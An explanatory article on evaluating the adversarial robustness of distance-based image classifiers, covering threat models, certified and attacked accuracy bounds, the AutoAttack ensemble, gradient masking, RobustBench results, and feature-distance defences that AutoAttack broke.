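# Measuring the adversarial robustness of distance-based classifiers: AutoAttack and certified lower bounds

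## Attacked, certified and exact robust accuracy

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks identical to a person. A network labels the original correctly and the copy incorrectly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that imperceptible changes could alter a network's prediction, and that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing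 Adversarial Examples* that networks misclassify such inputs with high confidence. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label under such changes.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) lists support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbour methods among the techniques that share this weakness with neural networks. Nearest neighbour methods are distance-based classifiers, which label an input by how close it lies to stored or learned points. Because distances obey simple geometry, it is often possible to prove how much change an input can withstand, as well as to test it with an attack. The 2 methods can give very different measures of robustness. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) reports a classifier that still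 labels 68.1% of test images correctly under attack, while a proof covers only 0.2% of them. Both figures are correct, because the first is an upper bound on the classifier's exact robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound.

### What the attacker may change

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. Two data sets recur throughout this field. MNIST consists of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, 3,072 numbers in all. An attack adds a change δ to the list. With no limit on δ the attacker could simply replace a 3 by an 8, so a measurement of robustness has to begin with a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to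 Adversarial Attacks*, treat this set as the first thing a robustness guarantee must specify. Usually it contains every change of size at most ε in some norm, a norm being a rule for measuring size. Two norms cover most of the work on images:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length.

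On MNIST the customary perturbation sizes are ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞ and ε = 1.58 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 784 pixels by 0.3, a change of Euclidean length 8.4, which is more than five times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 attacker can turn two pixels from black to white (length 1.41), which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 per pixel. Neither set of allowed changes therefore contains the other. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) shows more generally that when an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball have the same volume, the fraction of that volume they share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, and is already negligible at MNIST's 784. A robust accuracy is therefore nearly meaningless unless it is reported with its norm and ε.

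The perturbation sizes are partly convention. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255), and later work kept both values. The ℓ∞ size has a natural ceiling because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that.

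The odd-looking 1.58 comes from Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They wanted an ℓ2 ball with about the volume of a given ℓ∞ ball and used the conversion

$$\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\;\varepsilon_\infty$$

where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 784 and ε∞ = 0.1 this gives 1.58. Note the 0.1: the two customary MNIST sizes are not a matched pair, and the ℓ2 partner of 0.3 would be about 4.7. Wong and colleagues add a useful yardstick, namely that any two digits in the data set lie at least 3.24 apart. Since 1.58 is just under half of that, no altered image is within reach of two different originals, and nothing in the geometry of the data rules out a perfect score. For CIFAR-10 they converted 2/255 in ℓ∞ to 36/255 in ℓ2, a figure that comes out only if d counts the 1,024 pixels and not the 3,072 colour values.

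### The adversarial radius and its two bounds

Fix a classifier f, a norm, and a test input x with correct label y. The adversarial radius of x is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it:

$$r(x) = \min\{\,\|\delta\| \;:\; f(x+\delta) \neq y\,\}$$

If the classifier mislabels x, the radius r(x) is zero. Voráček and Hein define the radius this way for prototype classifiers, and count a point exactly on the boundary between two classes as an error. Exact robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test inputs with r(x) > ε. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows.

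Exact robust accuracy is a property of the classifier and the test set, independent of any attack or proof. It is hard to compute because its definition takes a minimum over every possible change to an input, in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Voráček and Hein note that the exact calculation is feasible for neural networks only when the network is quite small. Researchers therefore usually settle for bounds.

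An attack searches for a change of size at most ε that flips the label. If it finds one, r(x) ≤ ε, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the altered image. If it finds none, the input may still not be robust, because the search may have missed such a change. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs still labelled correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on exact robust accuracy because it counts both the truly robust inputs and those on which the attack missed a change that flips the label.

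A certificate works the other way round. It supplies a number b(x) together with a proof that b(x) ≤ r(x). When b(x) exceeds ε, no allowed change can alter the label, whatever method an attacker uses, including methods that nobody has invented yet. When b(x) falls short of ε, again nothing follows, since the true radius may be much larger than the proof could establish. Certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the proof covers, so it is a lower bound:

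$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{exact robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}$$

Suppose that out of 100 test images an attack breaks 30 and a proof covers 45. The remaining 25 are undecided, and the exact value lies somewhere between 45% and 70%. (Many papers report error rates instead, and then the bounds swap places: the attack gives the lower bound on the error and the proof gives the upper one.)

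The width of this interval reflects how precise the evaluation is, not how robust the classifier is. A weak attack raises the upper end. Mądry and colleagues tested a single MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with attacks of different strengths. Under the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the network's loss, accuracy was 95.6%. Under projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever it leaves it, accuracy fell to 93.2% with 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random starting points. The network's exact robust accuracy was the same throughout, and none of these figures can fall below it. They also found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step adversarial examples scored 90.9% against the one-step attack and 0.0% against the multi-step one. Because of results like these, researchers use standardized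 sets of strong attacks, usually AutoAttack.

A loose proof lowers the bottom end of the interval, because b(x) falls below the true radius wherever an inequality in the proof is not tight. Both effects appear in the results for one model of learned prototypes. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) trained it on MNIST and tested it at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞ in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*. Their proof, based on a quantity called the hypothesis margin, certified 79.4% of the test images, and 83.6% were still classified correctly under their attack. Two years later, Voráček and Hein attacked the same model with AutoAttack and certified it with a tighter bound. This shrank the interval to between 80.8% and 81.0%, which is narrow enough to count as a measurement of the model's robust accuracy. About two thirds of the improvement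 came from the better attack and one third from the better proof.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann distinguish certification, which yields a bound quickly, from verification, which computes the exact guarantee but can take combinatorially growing time for neural networks. They argue that comparing the two on accuracy alone is unfair, which is reasonable when speed matters. A low certified robust accuracy still means that the proof failed to cover many inputs, whatever the reason.

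### Three families of distance-based classifier

The oldest and simplest is the nearest neighbour classifier. It stores the whole training set, points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and gives a new input the label of the closest stored point:

$$f(x) = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \|x - x_i\|$$

A nearest prototype classifier follows the same rule with a different set of points. It keeps a set W of prototypes, each with a fixed class label c(w), and a distance d:

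$$f(x) = c(w^*), \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w \in W} d(x, w)$$

Nearest neighbour is the special case in which W is the training set. Learning the positions of the prototypes gives a much smaller and often better set. With 4,000 learned prototypes, Voráček and Hein reached 97.3% ordinary accuracy on MNIST, compared with 96.9% for nearest neighbour.

In both of these the closest point alone decides. In a radial basis function network, or RBF network, every point contributes. The network has learned centres $w_1, \dots, w_K$, and each responds to an input more weakly the farther away the input lies. The score of class c is a weighted sum of these responses plus a constant, and the class with the highest score wins:

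$$s_c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{c,k}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x, w_k)}{\sigma_k}\right) + \beta_c$$

The temperature $\sigma_k$ sets how fast the response decays with distance. Many RBF networks use the squared distance in the exponent, which makes each response a Gaussian bump. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues use "prototype" only for a point tied to one class, and "component" for a centre that is not. The same component may count in favour of one class and against another. They also point out that a distant centre with a large weight can outweigh the nearest one, so the most similar stored pattern need not determine the label. This makes RBF networks more flexible than prototype classifiers, but it also makes their decision boundaries harder to determine, because a boundary depends on all K distances at once.

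Suppose, for example, that a prototype of the right class is at (0, 0), a prototype of the wrong class is at (4, 0), the input is at (1, 3), and we use Euclidean distance. The input is √10 ≈ 3.16 from the right-class prototype and √18 ≈ 4.24 from the wrong-class one, so a nearest prototype classifier labels it correctly. The decision boundary is the vertical line x = 2, where points are equally far from both prototypes. The nearest boundary point to the input is (2, 3), so the adversarial radius is exactly 1.

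### Why the numbers are mostly about MNIST

Computer vision researchers moved on from MNIST as a test of ordinary accuracy long ago, but they still use it to test robustness. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, called it a toy data set that was nevertheless "far from being solved" for robustness. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still include it, alongside CIFAR-10 and a set of larger photographs.

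One reason is that training a network to have provable guarantees takes a long time. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained a small MNIST model this way in about five hours, a hundred to a thousand times as long as normal training. Wong and colleagues later cut this time considerably, but they describe MNIST as the only data set on which the exact form of their training was trivial to run.

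A more basic reason for distance-based classifiers is that they work on MNIST. Digits sit centred on a plain background, so two images of the same digit tend to be close pixel by pixel, unlike two photographs of the same kind of object. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour drops to 35.7% ordinary accuracy and the learned prototypes of Voráček and Hein to 49.2%, and robust accuracy cannot exceed these figures under any certification method. Khan and colleagues state that Euclidean distance between pixels is not meaningful for images. A strong MNIST result for a classifier that compares raw pixels is therefore poor evidence about photographs.

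MNIST also makes classifiers look more robust in ℓ∞ than they are. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of its pixel values lie near 0 and another 8% near 1, so rounding every pixel to black or white loses little information. It also erases almost any change smaller than 0.5. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues learned this kind of thresholding through training alone. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, and in effect produced copies of the image thresholded at different levels. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of images that a person labels as different digits but that become identical after rounding. A classifier that rounds must give both the same label, which raises its score on robustness tests with ε near 0.5.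 Rounding protects much less in ℓ2, where a budget of 1.58 is enough to push nine black pixels past 0.5 (√(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5).

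## How AutoAttack works and what it found

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with fixed settings that anyone can run on a new classifier without tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because researchers kept breaking classifiers that earlier papers had reported as robust. They blamed badly tuned attacks and uninformative gradients for much of the problem. Two of the attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used.

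### Projected gradient descent and its failures

A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest one. An attacker who knows the network can also compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the input raises some loss fastest. Attacks that use this knowledge are white-box attacks. PGD repeats one update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right)$$

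Here L is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label, and η is the step size. S is the set of allowed images, which are within ε of the original and have valid pixel values. The projection P_S moves any point outside S to the nearest point in S. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero entry moves by η before the projection.

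Users of PGD normally keep one step size η for the whole run. To test the effect of this choice, Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at the smallest step sizes, which gave no better final result. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. The best step size also differed between classifiers, so users can't choose a good value in advance.

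The usual loss causes a worse problem. Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the logits and y for the correct class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. In exact arithmetic this would not hurt an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But most networks run in single precision, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. If the correct logit leads the others by 110, their probabilities are around 10⁻⁴⁸ and round to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

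Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits can undo it, using a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was useless. Rescaling alone gave a much lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness. In the full evaluation, the same network had an ordinary accuracy of 81.3%. A cross-entropy attack reduced this only to 79.7%, even with the better step sizes described below, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%.

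Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. Rounding is one cause, but a classifier with jumps or flat regions in its scores can have the same problem at any scale.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, or APGD, keeps the PGD update but adjusts the step size as it goes. The user sets only the number of iterations. AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 iterations, as follows.

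1. The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the allowed set. In ℓ∞ this takes every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its permitted range.
2. Each later iteration computes the ordinary PGD point $z^{(k+1)}$, then combines 75% of the move towards it with 25% of the previous move (the momentum term):

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\!\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

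3. At iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, APGD checks its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After each halving, the search restarts from the point with the highest loss so far.

At the first checkpoint, for example, 16 successful updates out of 22 lead to a halving and 17 do not. The checkpoints come from a rule for the fractions $p_j$ of the total budget:

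$$p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\}$$

The gaps between checkpoints shrink from 22 iterations to 6. Early on, long runs of large steps explore the whole allowed set. Later, the steps get smaller and the search concentrates around the best point found. If the step size halves at every checkpoint, the last step has size ε/128. With a budget of 1,000 iterations, the checkpoints fall at the same fractions of the budget, so the exploration lasts ten times as long. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly with this larger budget but reached a higher value.

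### A loss that ignores scale

One way to avoid the vanishing gradient is to work with the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. It does not flatten out as cross-entropy does, but it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, and an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another difference of logits. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, is

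$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\left(\text{highest wrong-class logit}\right) - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the largest of all the logits, $z_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on.

For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with the first class correct, the DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, and adding a constant to all of them also leaves the loss unchanged. The cross-entropy loss is 0.149 for the original logits, but after multiplying them by 100, both the loss and its gradient round to zero.

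For a correctly classified input, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only after a mistake. Because of the denominator, the loss rises fastest when the second-highest class score approaches the correct class's score while the third-highest does not, so the attack concentrates on one wrong class.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which pushes the input towards a chosen wrong class t:

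$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

With the same four logits and the third class as target, this gives (1 − 5)/(5 − 0.5) = −0.89. The new denominator is needed because the old one would cancel the numerator whenever the target ranked third, making the loss −1 everywhere nearby, with no gradient. The formula needs at least four classes.

APGD with nine targets reduced accuracy more than untargeted APGD with five random restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on photographs, in one case by 12.5 percentage points. These comparisons used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar data set with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection). On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger for six of nine models.

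Croce and Hein also measured how much each of their two changes contributed. They compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy, the most consistently successful PGD version reduced average accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD reduced it to 54.0%. With the DLR loss, APGD reduced it to 48.5%. On average, the loss mattered far more than the step size. The CW loss came close to DLR at 49.5%, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

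Scale invariance is also useful for distance-based classifiers. A nearest prototype classifier has no logits, but an attack can use the negative distance to the closest prototype of each class instead. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1 multiplies these scores by 255. This should not affect the result of an attack, and it does not change the DLR loss that the attack maximizes.

### FAB, Square Attack and the worst-case rule

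Both APGD attacks look for any mistake within distance ε. The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. At each step, it uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards it. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class, which takes too much computation when there are hundreds. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers only the boundary between the correct class and one other class. FAB also relies on gradients, but Croce and Hein found it less sensitive to some forms of gradient masking.

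Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients, so flat or misleading gradients give no protection against it. It repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favour. The squares start at 80% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule.

The budget per image is the same for every model, data set and norm:

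| Attack | Runs | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes, that means every wrong class.

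An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This worst-case rule matters because the attacks fail on different models, and on different images for the same model. The next table gives the percentage accuracy under attack of networks by Carmon and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues. All the figures come from Croce and Hein, and the last column gives the accuracies the networks' designers had reported.

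| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
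| Atzmon, MNIST | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 | 97.35 |

For Carmon's network, the best single attack lowers accuracy almost as much as the full combination. For Wang and Zhang's, the combination lowers accuracy 2.2 points further than the best single attack, because APGD and FAB succeed on partly different images. Xiao's network uses a discontinuous function between its layers, so its gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. FAB changed none of its correct predictions, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Square Attack was by far the strongest of the four on this network.

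Each attack fails badly on at least one model. On one model outside the table, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, although two of the other attacks reduced it to 0%. On another, Square Attack left accuracy at 88.6%, while each of the three white-box attacks reduced it to less than 0.2%. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack.

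### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 of them trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 6 for ℓ2. In 48 of the 49 cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. Some papers had reported accuracy on only part of the test set, so a difference of a fraction of a point means little, but sampling cannot explain a drop of 30 points. Several defences whose designers had claimed record robustness were weaker than the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 44.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Three of the models whose accuracy fell to almost zero were distance-based.

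The one exception was a CIFAR-10 network reported at 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. The network's original evaluation used 180 restarts of a PGD variant at 200 iterations each, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack. Careful evaluation was therefore possible before AutoAttack, but few papers included it.

Run alone, targeted APGD-DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 45 of the 49 models, FAB for 39, APGD with cross-entropy for 21, and Square Attack for 17, including all 9 MNIST models. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 90.57% under both APGD attacks, 93.69% under FAB and 88.56% under Square Attack. A likely reason is that robust MNIST networks learn to threshold pixel values. A pixel well away from the threshold can change slightly without affecting the output, so its gradient is zero, although a large enough change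 would take it across the threshold.

This matters for prototype classifiers because researchers test them mostly on MNIST, the data set where gradient attacks did worst. A robust accuracy measured there with PGD alone is likely to be too high. The size of the error will depend on the classifier, since a plain Euclidean distance has no thresholds and its gradient is zero only at the prototype itself.

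Croce and Hein also tested nine cases of randomized classifiers, whose output for the same image can vary between runs. They averaged 20 gradients for every APGD step, used the untargeted losses, and mostly left out FAB, because its results lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can return them to the correct class. Accuracy was again lower than reported in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven. Cross-entropy was the best loss here because maximizing it keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, which makes the mistake more likely to recur on another run.

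### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

*RobustBench* (2021), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduces a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed perturbation sizes, which for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves. They apply the four attacks in sequence, each only to the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones, which saves time and gives the same worst-case result as running every attack on every image. The leaderboard uses only these upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left out certified accuracy because it often falls far below the true value, especially for networks not trained for certification.

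The RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack, accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time, and do not solve an optimization problem for each input. Defences that break these conditions often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier more robust. A nearest prototype classifier with Euclidean distance meets all three conditions. An RBF network may not, because its exponential responses and their gradients both round to zero for inputs far from every centre.

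AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy even for a classifier that meets the conditions. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence. Xiao's network is the standard example. AutoAttack cut its accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues cut it further to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one.

A black-box attack revealed the problem in this case when it beat the white-box attacks by a wide margin. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so such a result suggests masked gradients. Croce and colleagues added an automatic check for this to AutoAttack, which now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve. Other checks warn the user if the classifier appears to break one of the leaderboard's conditions.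 The automatic checks date from September 2021, according to a copy of the software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

The warning can fail to appear even when the reported accuracy is too high. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) combined an accurate network with a robust one and applied a nonlinear function, nearly flat in places, to the robust network's logits. When they attacked their CIFAR-100 model through this function, AutoAttack reported 42.97% accuracy, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the other attacks had missed. When they let the gradients partly bypass the function, accuracy fell to 41.80%, and Square Attack found no additional vulnerable images. The 12 images were only 0.12% of the 10,000 tested, below the threshold for a warning, but the first accuracy figure was 1.17 points too high.

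RobustBench's 2026 list for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ has both AutoAttack's figure and the lowest one that any attack has achieved. The top model, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, keeps 73.71%, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. Further attacks have lowered 16 of the 99 entries below AutoAttack's figure. Twelve of these drops are smaller than 0.4 points. The other four are much larger:

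| Defence (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞) | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson's network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a smooth substitute for the gradient |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier network | 72.08% | 68.94% | the same |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | adversarial examples made for the network it builds on |
| Xiao's network | 18.50% | 7.40% | repeated Square Attack |

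MeanSparse is an operator that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, which also removes much of the gradient. The attackers ran the network unchanged but computed gradients as if the operator were smooth. AutoAttack's figure would have put MeanSparse at the top of the list, but the corrected figure is lower than the unmodified network's, so the operator had added no measurable robustness. The leaderboard marks the evaluations of Stable Neural ODE and Xiao's network as potentially unreliable, but it doesn't mark either MeanSparse entry.

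All four defences add an unusual component to a network. For ordinary networks with standard adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), the known errors are tiny. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, a newer attack called MALT lowered the top model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. An entry may lack a lower figure only because nobody has attacked it further. Distance-based classifiers are closer to the four unusual defences than to ordinary networks, because few researchers have designed attacks specifically for them.

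### Cheaper attacks and attacks that return a radius

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) reports that AutoAttack takes about 100 times as long as a 20-step PGD attack. The paper's own attack gives comparable results in 3% of AutoAttack's time, mainly because it ranks the possible target classes and tries only the most promising ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that attacks like PGD overestimate robustness partly because they usually maximize a loss that stands in for classification error, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a misclassification. The paper's attack, BETA, instead uses the margin between the wrong and the correct class, and it matches AutoAttack's estimates without multiple restarts.

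Other researchers shorten AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, which it considers ineffective against the models it tests, and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. That difference is acceptable for comparing similar networks on CIFAR-10, but shortening the attack would be riskier on MNIST, particularly without Square Attack.

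All these methods give a yes-or-no result at one value of ε. An image that AutoAttack breaks at ε = 0.3 may have an adversarial radius of 0.29 or of 0.01. A certificate often gives a separate radius for each image, so the natural comparison is with an attack that also returns a radius. In the previous section's example with two prototypes, the true radius was 1. AutoAttack at ε = 1.2 would show only that the input is vulnerable. An attack that searched for the smallest adversarial change might return 1.05, which, with a certified radius of 0.9, would show that the true radius is between 0.9 and 1.05.

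Attacks of this kind, including FAB, are called minimum-norm attacks, which are different from "minimum-margin" attacks. Bai and colleagues use a minimum-margin AutoAttack that records the gap between the two largest class probabilities at every APGD step and returns the change with the smallest gap. They use it because standard AutoAttack does not keep the altered image when an attack fails. Since ε stays fixed, the method finds the lowest confidence within a given distance and does not estimate the adversarial radius. The margin in the 2022 attack is also a difference between class scores.

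Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, converted APGD into a minimum-norm attack. The attack starts from an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. When it finds an adversarial example, it shrinks the search region towards the size of that example's perturbation, and otherwise it enlarges the region. A single run over a test set gives an upper bound on each image's radius, and together these bounds give the attacked accuracy at every ε.

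They used 17 robust networks to choose a combination of this attack and several others, then tested it on 13 more for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared it with AutoAttack by measuring how close each method's accuracy curve came to the best result of any attack in their collection. At the largest budget, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞.

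The ℓ∞ differences were small. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% of the best achievable result on those networks, and the new combination scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. In ℓ2, AutoAttack's lowest score was 93.7%, on a network where the combination scored 98.4%. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten values of ε per network and joined the points with straight lines. This somewhat favours the new combination, because the lines overstate the accuracy wherever the true curve is below them.

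They also found that the choice of ε affects rankings. When they changed ε from the leaderboard's standard ℓ2 value on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks shifted by at least five places. One classifier may be more robust than another to small changes in the input but less robust to large ones.

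## Distance-based defences that AutoAttack reduced to almost zero

Three of the networks that Croce and Hein broke almost completely rely on distances between features, the lists of numbers that a deep network's inner layers output, rather than distances between pixels. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) train the features to gather around fixed class centres. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) let the network learn the centres instead of fixing them. In *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019) add units that respond to distance as the centres of an RBF network do.

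The table gives percentage accuracies from Croce and Hein, all for ℓ∞ attacks. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and the last is for MNIST at ε = 0.3.

| Defence | No attack | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
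| The same, adversarially trained | 80.89 | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16 | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | 98.86 | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

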